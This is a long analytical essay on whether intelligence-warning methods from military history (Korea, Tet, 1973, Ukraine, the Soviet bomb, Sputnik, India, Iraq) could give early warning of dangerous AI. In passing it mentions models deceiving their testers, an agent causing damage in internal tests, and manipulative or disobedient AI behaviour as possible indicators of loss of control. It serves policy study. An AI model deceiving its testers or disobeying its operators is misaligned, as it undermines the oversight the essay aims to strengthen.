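Grabo wrote that the "ultimate achievement" of warning analysis is recognizing that an adversary has decided to do something. The American military's definition of an indicator, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, likewise refers to an adversary's intention or capability to adopt or reject a course of action. In AI there may be no such course of action. Staff decide to train a better model, and it also gains an ability that nobody asked for. The CIA concluded in its summary of American experience that wars hardly ever happen by chance, accident or drift, but an AI disaster might.

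One answer is to look for ordinary decisions instead of hostile ones. The CIA wanted analysts to diagram causes and events to find the points where somebody must make a choice before an activity can go ahead. An AI developer must make such a choice before it starts a large training run, lets its staff use the model, connects the model to outside networks or releases it. Analysts could watch for each of these decisions, or a law could require the developer to report them.

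The CIA also criticized the habit of assuming that leaders choose the best course before acting. Leaders may instead begin to act, see the first results and only then choose. The outline included negligence in this category. This pattern fits a general staff less well than it fits a company discovering what it has built.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues remove the adversary by defining an indicator as a behaviour of an AI system that could signal progression towards loss of control. This change is legitimate, since the CIA itself had compared indications analysis to a doctor's assessment of symptoms, which needs no enemy. But doctors know what a symptom means because they have seen many patients with it and know what became of them. Nobody has observed an AI system progress to a full loss of control, so nobody can say how often a given behaviour precedes one. Analysts can count how often models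 deceive their testers, but Bayes' rule also requires the rate of deception in cases that end in loss of control, and they have no such cases to count.

The objection mostly does not apply to a rival state's use of AI. A government that plans to attack with AI has to decide to do so, and it will probably make other preparations that analysts already know how to look for. One criminal's misuse of an American company's model is much harder to foresee. Grabo thought it ridiculous to expect warning of coups and assassinations, which a few people or even one person may plot in secret. At most, she would ask analysts to recognize situations where such an act would set off a larger crisis. By the same reasoning, analysts could say that a newly released model makes a certain crime easier, but could not be expected to name the criminal.

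### Capabilities that become known at release

If outsiders first learn of a capability when the developer releases the model, they have no advance warning. The objection is stronger if developers do not know about the capability before release either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". If that were strictly true, even a spy in the laboratory could not warn of a capability before the model was deployed.

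Users of an AI model will always find some abilities that testers missed, but testers can find many before release, especially when they are looking for a specific danger such as the ability to break into networks. The company's staff could tell the government before release whatever they learn from testing and internal use. A warning service could therefore close the gap between what the company knows and what officials know. It could do little about abilities that nobody has found yet, although releasing the model to a few customers first would expose some of them while the damage was still small.

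Harm also comes some time after release, because criminals need to learn how to use a new model. If defenders can repair their software in two weeks and a serious attack takes two months to organize, a warning on the day of release is early enough, but if the repairs take a year, even a warning a month before release is too late. The mismatch therefore depends as much on response time as on secrecy, and it will be worst for slow-moving organizations.

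A rival state is the harder case because it may never release its best models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secret models in internal use as harder to monitor than released ones, and suggests spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as sources. These are traditional intelligence methods, but they would be used to find out a fact about a model rather than to detect movements of any kind.

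Release is a poor dividing line for harmful behaviour by AI systems, because agents can do damage during internal tests, as OpenAI's did. After release, the public also becomes a large, free source of information. *Signals in the Noise* gives priority to collecting transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour. These reports come too late to prevent the incidents they describe, but they might come early enough to help prevent worse ones.

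### Which signs would discriminate better

A useful sign has to be common before a dangerous capability jump and rare otherwise. The table applies Bayes' rule to two more candidates, again using invented numbers and a prior of 2%.

| Sign | Rate when the threat is real | Rate when it is not | Probability after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military mobilization | 90% | 3% | 38% |
| New data centre | 95% | 85% | 2.2% |
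| Developer holds back a finished model | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| Model breaks into a realistic test network unaided | 80% | 1% | 62% |

The test result is the most informative of the AI signs, but it comes after the model exists and people are using it, even if only inside the company. The agencies that watched the Warsaw Pact had the same problem with final troop movements, which were informative but came late.

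A developer's conduct is an intermediate kind of evidence. If it delays a finished product, suddenly tightens its security or asks for a private meeting with officials, something unusual may have happened. Grabo would have entered all of this in her chronology, on the principle that although many anomalies come to nothing, "all crises are made up of anomalies". But companies also hold products back because they are short of computing power or want publicity, and once they knew officials were watching for such behaviour, they could stage or avoid it.

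The automation of AI research might give earlier notice. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Unlike buying chips, neither is routine for a developer. But they would show only that progress in general was about to speed up, not which dangerous ability would come next or when. Each could also give warning only once, because a developer that had crossed the threshold would stay past it.

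*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes monitoring rival states by watching the power use of data centres, chip smuggling and the most important researchers. Most of these indicators measure capacity, so the data-centre arithmetic applies to them too. The paper also reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their own lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. A false alarm about a rival's AI could similarly encourage developers at home to take risks they would otherwise refuse.

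### Preparing before there are indicators

Another way to deal with weak indicators is to rely on them less. Jack Davis, a long-serving CIA analyst (not the Davis who wrote *A Watchman for All Seasons*), argued for this in *Strategic Warning* (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted analysts to help officials decide, "in advance of specific indicators of danger", which of many plausible threats deserved preparation. Analysts should choose subjects by the damage a threat could do rather than by its likelihood. Success would be measured more by how much damage the government prevented or limited than by accurate prediction. He compared this to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit lights, locks and an alarm.

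He used "tactical warning" more broadly than Grabo did, for notice of any specific incident, including a menacing weapons breakthrough. By that definition, notice that a particular company is about to finish a particular dangerous model would be tactical, and he thought even the best intelligence services would sometimes miss such incidents. Strategic warning in his sense would mean telling hospitals and banks that models able to break into their systems were coming, whoever built them. All four mismatches matter much less to this kind of warning because it does not depend on detecting anyone's preparations.

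Jack Davis kept indicators but asked analysts to question their assumptions about what was driving a situation, and to consider how that driver might develop, what might trigger a sudden change, and which signposts would show the danger rising or falling. In his example, analysts believe a friendly government is safe because its security forces are loyal, but public anger about the economy may matter more, in which case they should watch church sermons and the price of rice. An analyst of AI might start from the belief that progress depends on ever more chips, ask what would follow if it did not, and look for signs of cheaper training methods.

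The weakness of his approach is that officials can easily believe a general warning and still ignore it. By his account, officials had received and believed strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September, but did not take measures equal to the threat, partly because of the cost and inconvenience. He proposed that the officials who would have to pay for the defences should take part in every stage of the work, including the choice of indicators. He conceded that they might bend the analysis to suit their policies, as had happened over Vietnam and Central America. In AI, much of the cost would fall on the developers, and involving them on the same terms would let companies help choose the indicators the government used to judge them.

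He also recorded that a senior official was indignant about warnings that seemed to be written only to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. The council Easterly proposes would produce a weekly assessment, so it could draw the same complaint. In a quiet week, it would have to be willing to report that nothing had changed.

Langan Riekhof and Lin call warning increasingly essential for new technologies, but they point out that military surprises have usually had a perpetrator with a purpose. A technology may be so transformational that its impact matters more than the actors, and some disruptions may involve no human intention at all. In such cases, indicators based on somebody's preparations would track the wrong things.

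They also doubt that most surprises come from the invention itself. A technology can surprise people by arriving early, spreading faster than expected or combining with something else, and its side effects may appear decades later. They suspect that the greatest risk is failing to anticipate how people will use it. Their example is the small consumer drone, made for photographers and hobbyists, which soldiers in Ukraine used to spot for artillery and drop grenades. Anyone could have bought one and tested it, but even a complete list of its capabilities would not have shown how armies were going to use it.

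Langan Riekhof and Lin call for preparation as well as foresight. They want governments to rehearse response plans, write rules before a technology matures, decide in advance how to inform the public, and assign someone to argue for the unlikely case. They quote the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does". They add that when every inquiry looks for a missed warning, officials who failed to prepare can escape blame.

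This is persuasive for measures that are worth having whatever happens, such as faster software repairs and reliable backups, but less so for measures that a country could not sustain permanently. A hospital can disconnect itself from the internet for a week but not for a year, so someone has to decide when to do it. Sarma and colleagues combine the two approaches. They note that defence planners prepare options without waiting for agreement on probabilities, and they want the same for AI, with concrete triggers for reassessing the plans.

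Preparation also helps least with a full loss of control, the most extreme of the three problems. A rehearsed response plan may be of little use once the operator can no longer contain the system. Any warning would have to come while people could still stop the system, and analysts know least about what the signs mean at that stage.

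## What the record of military warning shows

The Warsaw Pact never attacked NATO, so indications analysis was never tested on the war it was designed to predict. Its record comes from smaller wars and invasions. In the best-known cases, someone usually noticed the preparations in time. But analysts often misjudged the date or scale of the attack, and leaders often did not believe them.

### Korea and Czechoslovakia

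Grabo described intelligence officers discussing whether the method worked. One pointed out that analysts using it had correctly forecast the North Korean attack of June 1950 and China's later entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, "because no one believed you".

The Watch Committee did not yet exist in June 1950, so the analysts had no established way of making themselves heard. But the anecdote leaves out how many other attacks the same analysts had forecast, and leaders were also hearing from people who disagreed with them. Jonathan Corrado, the Korea Society's policy director, found that contradictory analysis undercut the warnings of Chinese intervention, and that bias and political pressure reinforced each other (summarized in Korea Society, 2021). According to The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate*, perhaps the most serious failure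 was that people presenting intelligence could not keep their own opinions, or their wish to please superiors, out of it. An official in 1950 therefore had to choose between conflicting judgements and could not easily have known which analysts were right.

In the summer of 1968, Soviet forces gathered around Czechoslovakia, where a reforming communist government had alarmed Moscow. According to Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*, the CIA reported the build-up on 2 August and said an invasion could follow in two weeks. On 20 August it noted that Soviet leaders had cut short their holidays for an emergency meeting, probably connected to an invasion. President Johnson rejected that interpretation, and the troops crossed the border that night.

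"Clearly warned" is a little generous. In late July some intelligence officials still thought the movements looked more like an exercise than preparation for combat, and a warning that an army could invade is weaker than a warning that it probably will. The warning of 20 August was of the stronger kind, but it came only hours before the invasion. Even if Johnson had accepted it, he could have done little, because the United States was not going to fight for Czechoslovakia.

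### Israel's checklist in 1973

Israel depended on reservists and needed time to call them up. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, writes that Israeli planners expected at least 48 hours of unmistakable notice before an Egyptian attack. They also had an informal checklist, "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt.

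Egypt's military doctrine, which came from the Soviet Union, called for opening a war with a large bombing campaign. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and concluded that its air force could not be ready before the winter. But the Egyptians had judged Israel's air defences too strong for such a campaign and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

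Egypt also changed what Israel considered normal. From the late 1960s it held a yearly exercise near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. About a week before the 1973 war, Egypt announced that it was mobilizing reservists for that year's exercise. On 4 October it publicly released 20,000 of them. Israeli commanders realized only on 5 October that this was not an exercise, and they ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

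Israel had plenty of information, but its indicator list made that information harder to interpret. Zeira's reasoning was sensible, since he had studied the enemy's doctrine and its behaviour in the 1967 war, as Grabo advised. The list failed because Egypt had found another way to fight. An AI indicator list based on counting chips could fail in the same way if a developer found a way to train with fewer chips.

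*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that Israeli leaders received warnings but were reluctant to mobilize because calling up the reserves would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

Copple sees the same mistakes in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Israeli intelligence had obtained the attack plan more than a year earlier, but officials dismissed it as "aspirational" because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities.

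American agencies also failed in 1973. According to *National Intelligence Warning*, an article written at the National Security Agency around 1980, they had reported the indications properly, but nobody had turned them into a clear warning. In 1974 the agencies introduced the Alert Memorandum, a document in which the director of central intelligence explicitly warned policymakers of a developing danger. The memorandum required no new staff or money, only a decision to put the warning in a form that officials would recognize.

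### The Tet Offensive

On 30 January 1968, during Tet, the Vietnamese lunar new year, nearly 70,000 communist soldiers began attacks across South Vietnam, according to Kitchens in *Crisis and Intelligence*. Historians disagree about how well American intelligence performed. Borer, Twining and Burkett (2013), in *Problems in the Intelligence-Policy Nexus*, argue that the agencies gave unambiguous warning. As Copple summarizes their argument, presidents and defence leaders did not widely recognize the warning because they were pursuing other policies. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Reconsidering 1968 Tet Offensive*, however, analysts expected a large attack but did not think it would come during Tet or be nationwide.

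The warnings themselves support the second view. The CIA's *Warning of the Tet Offensive*, a briefing for the president's intelligence advisers later in 1968, quotes several of them:

- On 20 January General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, reported that the enemy might act before, during or after Tet.
- On 28 January the CIA reported evidence of widespread, coordinated attacks in the near future. It could not yet tell whether the enemy was planning "an all-out, country-wide offensive".
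- On 29 January the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the communists would probably wait until after the holiday.

These warnings were serious, but all of them were ambiguous. Analysts got the timing wrong because they thought the Vietnamese valued the holiday too much to fight during it. They underestimated the scale because they believed their own side's estimates of enemy losses and low morale. The CIA's *Intelligence Warning of the Tet Offensive in South Vietnam*, an interim report by several agencies, adds that communist propaganda had promised "great offensives" before and none had materialized.

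The reporting also contained a great deal of noise. The CIA received up to 200 reports a day from human sources and the military's intelligence centre about 600, and warnings of attacks on some cities came every day. The communists kept their plans so secret that attacking units received their orders only 24 to 72 hours in advance. But the secrecy also led some units to attack a day early, which gave the offensive away.

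Commanders still made good use of the general warning. On 10 January Westmoreland cancelled operations in the north of the country and moved forces closer to Saigon. After the premature attacks he put all his units on full alert, which, according to the Seventh Air Force, saved the large air base at Tan Son Nhut. The South Vietnamese army was less ready. When no attack came before the holiday, its general staff had let half the troops go on leave, and by 30 January it was too late to recall them.

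The quality of warning also varied by region. In the central highlands, all the sources pointed to attacks, and American forces defended the town of Pleiku very successfully. In the Mekong Delta, the senior American adviser said Westmoreland's alert of 30 January was the only warning he received.

The agencies called this a considerable achievement. They were judging their own work, but outsiders broadly agreed. PFIAB, the board that advised the president on intelligence, found no precise warning of the time and place of each major attack, but it also found that the general alert had led commanders to act. Tet suggests that a warning can be useful even if its date and scale are wrong, provided that some of the useful responses are quick and easy.

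### Afghanistan and Ukraine

Borer, Twining and Burkett also count the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a case of unambiguous warning. In September 1979 President Carter learned from an Alert Memorandum that Soviet leaders might be about to commit their own forces. But most analysts expected Moscow to increase its involvement gradually, with more advisers and a few small units. The evidence became much firmer in December, when Soviet troops gathered near the border, but by then the invasion was only days or weeks away.

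Ukraine is probably the method's clearest success, and was also much closer to the problem the method was built for. Russia had massed a large force near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then announced its withdrawal, so the build-up later that year was not conclusive by itself. Copple writes that American and British services warned their governments roughly three months before the February 2022 invasion. Russia then moved forces towards the border from its central and western military districts. On 19 February, five days before the invasion, satellite images showed field hospitals near the border.

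According to Ikani, the American warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine described in great detail what later happened, and included the judgement that President Putin would decide at the last minute. The Biden administration accepted the warnings, but the French and German governments did not, despite persistent American efforts to persuade them. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

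The French and Germans had reasons for their doubts. American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul had surprised Washington only months before. A French insider said that Paris considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation. A government that issued several alarming statements about AI models that turned out to be harmless could expect similar doubts about its next warning.

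### Surprise despite warning

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts argues that intelligence services usually do warn of surprise attacks, and that the attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings. This describes Czechoslovakia well, as well as Paris and Berlin in 2022. It describes Israel in 1973 less well, because much of the disbelief was inside military intelligence. At Tet, analysts and commanders shared a mistaken picture of the enemy.

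Sometimes a warning does not reach the people who need it. Copple writes that before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country expects to abandon its embassies within days. The Navy did not tell the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii. Both services were under orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible. AI developers' reluctance to share what they know could also keep warnings from the people who need them.

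Ikani proposes to judge these stages separately. She grades the analysis of the threat, the communication of the warning and the political response on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. Under her definition, the American warning about Ukraine was a full success even though the invasion went ahead, because leaders received it in time, understood it and considered what to do.

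She applies the typology to three cases, using 23 public records:

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

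The election case is the most relevant to AI because the target was a private organization. American agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent telephoned the committee in September, and the switchboard transferred him to a help desk. The employee he later reached doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails the next month.

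Before Russia annexed Crimea, warnings reached the officials who needed them. The EU's consulate in Crimea reported suspicious troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly told their colleagues that Russia would go further. Other officials considered the two men too hostile to Russia and discounted their warnings. Several governments also had energy ties with Moscow that they did not want to damage.

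Ikani's approach is better than labelling each case a success or a failure, because each stage needs a different remedy. More satellites, for example, would not have helped the FBI agent. But the boundaries between her grades are matters of judgement, so another scholar could easily grade the same records differently. She also counts the political response as successful when leaders dismiss a warning "on substance", and it can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether they did that or did not want to hear it.

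### An attempt to measure the indicators

In the early 1960s two researchers tried to find out whether different kinds of attack would produce different patterns of indicators. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, began with the 123 indicators that the National Indications Center used for the Soviet Union and its allies. They picked 28 that seemed important and representative, and defined seven possibilities:

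- a premeditated surprise attack
- a pre-emptive attack
- escalation from limited to general war
- limited war
- guerrilla warfare
- a diplomatic crisis with no military intent
- military suppression of an internal conflict

Five people with experience of warning then made 196 judgements each, rating how each indicator would affect the credibility of each possibility, from +2 for strong evidence in favour to −2 for strong evidence against. They agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. When the researchers asked for reasons, they found that some of the disagreement came from different understandings of terms such as "limited war". Clearer definitions removed much of it, but not all.

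The researchers responded by breaking every hostile action into seven parts, including who attacks, where, with what forces and with how much surprise. This scheme could describe several hundred thousand actions, but they thought fewer than 50 were plausible.

For the statistical analysis, the researchers returned to the original seven possibilities and reduced the indicators to eight. They averaged the five judges' weights, which gave each possibility a profile of eight numbers. An indicator with the same weight for two possibilities doesn't help tell them apart. The researchers compared the profiles using canonical variates, a technique that combines the weights into new axes that separate the possibilities as clearly as possible. They ran the analysis on an IBM 709 computer, and two axes captured 76% of the information in the profiles. The table shows how much each indicator contributed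 to those axes.

| Indicator | Horizontal axis (52%) | Vertical axis (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers and long-range bombers move to forward bases | 0.13 | 1.58 |
| Submarine barrier operations expand | −0.86 | −0.19 |
| New codes or transmission systems appear widely | −0.34 | −0.20 |
| Military security tightens | 0.03 | −0.67 |
| Tactical aircraft stand down for maintenance | −0.04 | −1.29 |
| Allied communist leaders consult Moscow and Beijing | 0.56 | 1.04 |
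| Propaganda suddenly softens | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Soviet scientists cancel visits abroad or return home | 0.07 | 0.68 |

To place a possibility on an axis, the computer multiplied the possibility's average weight for each indicator by that indicator's number in the table and added up the results. For example, if the judges had given expanded submarine operations an average weight of +2 for surprise attack, the possibility would have moved 1.72 units to the left.

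The horizontal axis separated general war from smaller conflicts. Surprise attack and pre-emption were on the left, limited war, guerrilla warfare and internal suppression were clustered on the right, and escalation was about midway between. The vertical axis separated escalation from pre-emption. Ramsey and Boerner explained that a country planning to strike first would probably avoid moving bombers forward, holding a conference of allies or cancelling scientists' visits, because all three would be easy to detect. They had expected surprise attack to be close to pre-emption on this axis too, but it was about halfway up, perhaps because the judges were unsure how much deception to expect.

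Ramsey and Boerner were encouraged that a "totally objective and dispassionate" analysis had corroborated their intuitions. But the computer had only rearranged the opinions of five warning specialists, so it is not surprising that the results matched the intuitions of people in the same field. Nobody compared the weights with what had happened before real wars. A weight of +2 also doesn't measure how many times more likely an indicator is before an attack than at other times, so analysts could not use it in Bayes' rule.

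They admitted several other limits. The judges considered each indicator alone, although analysts normally consider them in combination. The descriptions used words such as "major" instead of quantities and left out places and dates. The judges had to imagine the international situation. The weights did not reflect how likely each step was to occur or how likely collectors were to detect it.

The argument about definitions may have been the most useful part of the exercise. People writing indicators for AI could repeat the exercise with little effort, and they would probably find that they disagreed about what they were trying to warn of. They would still not know whether their indicators tend to come before harm.

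### The cases nobody counts

These cases are all famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample for judging how often warning works. Copple writes that for every success like Ukraine there have been dozens of failures like 1973 and Pearl Harbor. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, says in its introduction to an interview with Betts that successes such as thwarted attacks are "far more numerous" than successful attacks. The college also published Copple's article, and neither piece gives a count.

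A proper test would need to include warnings that came to nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency warns of eight out of ten attacks but also issues 40 warnings of attacks that never come. Only one warning in six is then correct, and a leader who ignores most of them is not obviously foolish. Betts's point about disbelief is therefore hard to assess without knowing how often disbelief turned out to be right.

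*National Intelligence Warning* gives a partial record of how accurate warnings were. It counts 24 Alert Memoranda between September 1974 and August 1976, and about 23 more after the agencies revived them in November 1978. It calls the assessments "remarkably accurate" in many instances but does not report how many were wrong.

Even with a full list, it would be difficult to judge which warnings were right. If a warning leads a government to reinforce its border and the enemy then calls off the attack, the warning will look like a false alarm. Ikani quotes an earlier scholar's remark that most successful warnings appear to be false alarms for this reason. Historians would need the enemy's records to tell the difference, and these often remain secret for decades.

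Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. CIA's *The Intelligence Background of the Current Communist Offensive* (1968), written in the weeks after the Tet attacks began, states that evidence of a widespread offensive connected with the Tet season had been building up. That is more confident than what the agency wrote on 28 January. Historians who already know the date of an attack can pick out the reports that pointed to it and pass over the hundreds of others that arrived on the same day.

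Copple advises governments to base their plans on ambiguous warning and the enemy's readiness to fight, and to stop depending on unambiguous warning. She recalls a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and ended up disagreeing more than when they started. Her advice seems right for AI too, where the evidence is likely to be even less clear. But following it means acting on more false alarms, and the military record gives little idea of how many to expect.

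## Surprises about foreign technology, from the Soviet bomb to DeepSeek

Foreign research programmes are a closer comparison for frontier AI than invasions. Scientists can build a bomb or a satellite without an army mobilizing, and for years much of the work looks like ordinary science and industry. American intelligence agencies have a mixed record with such programmes. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, judged correctly when the Soviets could launch a satellite, missed India's nuclear tests of 1998, and raised a false alarm about Iraq's weapons in 2002. All four cases were easier than AI in one respect, because the agencies knew to look for a government programme and a government's decision.

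### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this was at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had predicted, citing the CIA director's memorandum to President Truman of 6 July 1948, but the memorandum does not support that figure. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

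That was still a bad miss, and the estimates had got worse with time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces what the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates told its readers:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
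| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts, many of whom had worked on intelligence for the wartime Manhattan Project, had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the Second World War began, and the interior ministry ran the weapons plants deep inside the country. So the analysts turned to things they thought they could measure, above all uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing ore. The analysts believed these shortages were holding the programme back, which probably explains why their expected date for the first Soviet bomb slipped towards 1953.

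American analysts filled the gaps in their knowledge of the Soviet program with America's own history. In 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had built in December 1942, and concluded that a Soviet bomb was at least about three years away. They ignored advantages the Soviets had over the Americans of 1942: captured German scientists, spies in the Manhattan Project, and the certainty that a bomb could work.

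The analysts also disbelieved a very good piece of evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making large amounts of very pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury writes that such a large amount at that purity could have had no other use. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

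The analysts could calculate from the calcium that the Soviets might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they acknowledged that this implied two large reactors, but objected that the known ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They trusted pre-war geological surveys more than a well-placed source. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

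The CIA made a similar mistake about reactors. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the agency knew that the Soviets could produce large amounts of heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors use, but did not know that they had chosen a graphite reactor for the bomb because it was quicker.

The Americans learned of the test from radioactive debris that a weather plane collected on its filters on 3 September while flying from Japan to Alaska (Burr 2009). This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The Air Force could tolerate so many false alarms because it first responded to an alert only with more flights and laboratory work. By 9 September, according to *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr 2019), the CIA's director was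 telling Truman that an atomic explosion in Asia might have caused the debris. Yet on 20 September the agency's analysts issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months" and that he did not think the agency had been surprised. The error was roughly that small if measured from the earliest date in the estimate, but not if measured from the date the analysts had called most probable. A senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Anyone who publishes a range of dates for an AI capability faces the same temptation to measure the error from whichever end of the range is closer.

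### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, that US intelligence agencies had seen it coming, although many Americans assumed they had missed it. The CIA has an obvious interest in this account, but the estimates support it. In December 1955 analysts estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that the Soviets could do it that year.

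The analysts were much less sure of the date. In July 1957 they received a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague "we will launch it this September or October". Other Soviet statements were vaguer, and a report of 30 September suggested that no launch was imminent. According to an introduction to the CIA's declassified Sputnik files, the agency's scientific office had called a launch imminent in June. But on 5 July the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote to the Pentagon that the same office had too little evidence to assign a probability to any launch date. The letter is better evidence of what the office thought, since it was written before the launch.

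The missing date probably made little difference, because President Eisenhower had already had years to respond. From 1954 CIA officials argued that the first country to launch a satellite would gain great prestige and that the United States should try to be first. In 1955 the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which had better scientific instruments, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and would have been ready a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles, and he did not consider the launch a race.

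This was a successful warning by Ikani's standard, though Eisenhower seems to have misjudged how the public would react. The CIA had briefed him and a few senior members of Congress, but nobody had prepared anyone else, and the resulting panic led to accusations of a "missile gap". Langan Riekhof and Lin classify Sputnik as a surprise to the United States because Americans considered the Soviet Union technologically backward, but that describes the public much better than the White House.

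In 1958 the CIA reviewed its estimates and found it had been slightly lucky. It had said that the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957, but had never predicted that they *would*. Similarly, an analyst may be able to judge that a Chinese AI company has the chips and staff to train a certain kind of model this year without knowing whether it will.

### India's nuclear tests

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and from then on foreign experts knew that it could test again at any time. American intelligence missed India's decision to do so and gave no warning before a series of tests began on 11 May 1998. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, records that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had just won power, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons".

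After the tests, David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed what had gone wrong. In a press conference that the CIA (1998) published, he said that officials and analysts had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". American politicians often drop campaign promises once in office, and testing would bring heavy economic costs, so the analysts did not take the manifesto literally. Indian leaders encouraged this view in April by telling American officials that they planned a long review of defence policy. Some of those leaders may have been sincere, since Jeremiah had evidence that not all of them knew about the tests.

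An earlier success had made the Americans' task harder. In late 1995 their satellites photographed what looked like test preparations, although the pictures were "as clear as mud", according to Burr (2013). American diplomats protested, and India called off the test. But the protest also showed India what the satellites could see. Clark (2021) writes that the Indian government came to understand very well which signs American photo analysts looked for, and that it avoided showing them when it prepared the 1998 tests. Jeremiah thought the disclosure had probably done a little damage but that using the intelligence in 1995 had been worth it.

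He also found that the agencies had given India little attention, with only one analyst regularly assigned to the problem. When Jeremiah put ten analysts on it for five days after the tests, they could piece together signs that something was happening. But similar activity had gone on at the site for years, so the question was how unusual the last few days had been.

Pakistan claimed that it had warned Washington about the tests. Jeremiah replied that it had been doing so "since about 1974, I think". A warning repeated for 24 years will be correct if the event ever happens, but nobody can use it to decide when to act. Jeremiah also did not believe that a better warning would have helped in 1998, because he did not think the United States could have talked the new government out of testing.

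### Iraq and the false alarm

In October 2002 American agencies made the opposite mistake. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded a different view. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its forces found no such weapons programmes. In 2005 an official commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", according to the Arms Control Association.

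The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. The commission, whose findings OnTheIssues reproduces, blamed a failure to do proper technical analysis. It added that the other evidence of a nuclear programme was very thin, and that the agencies did not make this clear to their readers. Doubts about the tubes were also public before the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute reported in October 2002 that some government analysts thought the tubes might have a non-nuclear use, and the head of the UN's nuclear agency twice told the Security Council before the war that they were unsuitable for centrifuges.

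The Bitterfeld calcium and the tubes were both industrial goods that might have been for a bomb. In 1947 analysts discounted the calcium, which had practically no innocent use in such quantities, and in 2002 they relied on the tubes, which had a very plausible one. In both cases, they could have judged the diagnostic value of the evidence better by asking how often a country with no bomb programme would want such goods. AI chips are much more like the tubes, because a company can use the same chips to train a frontier model or to run a shopping site.

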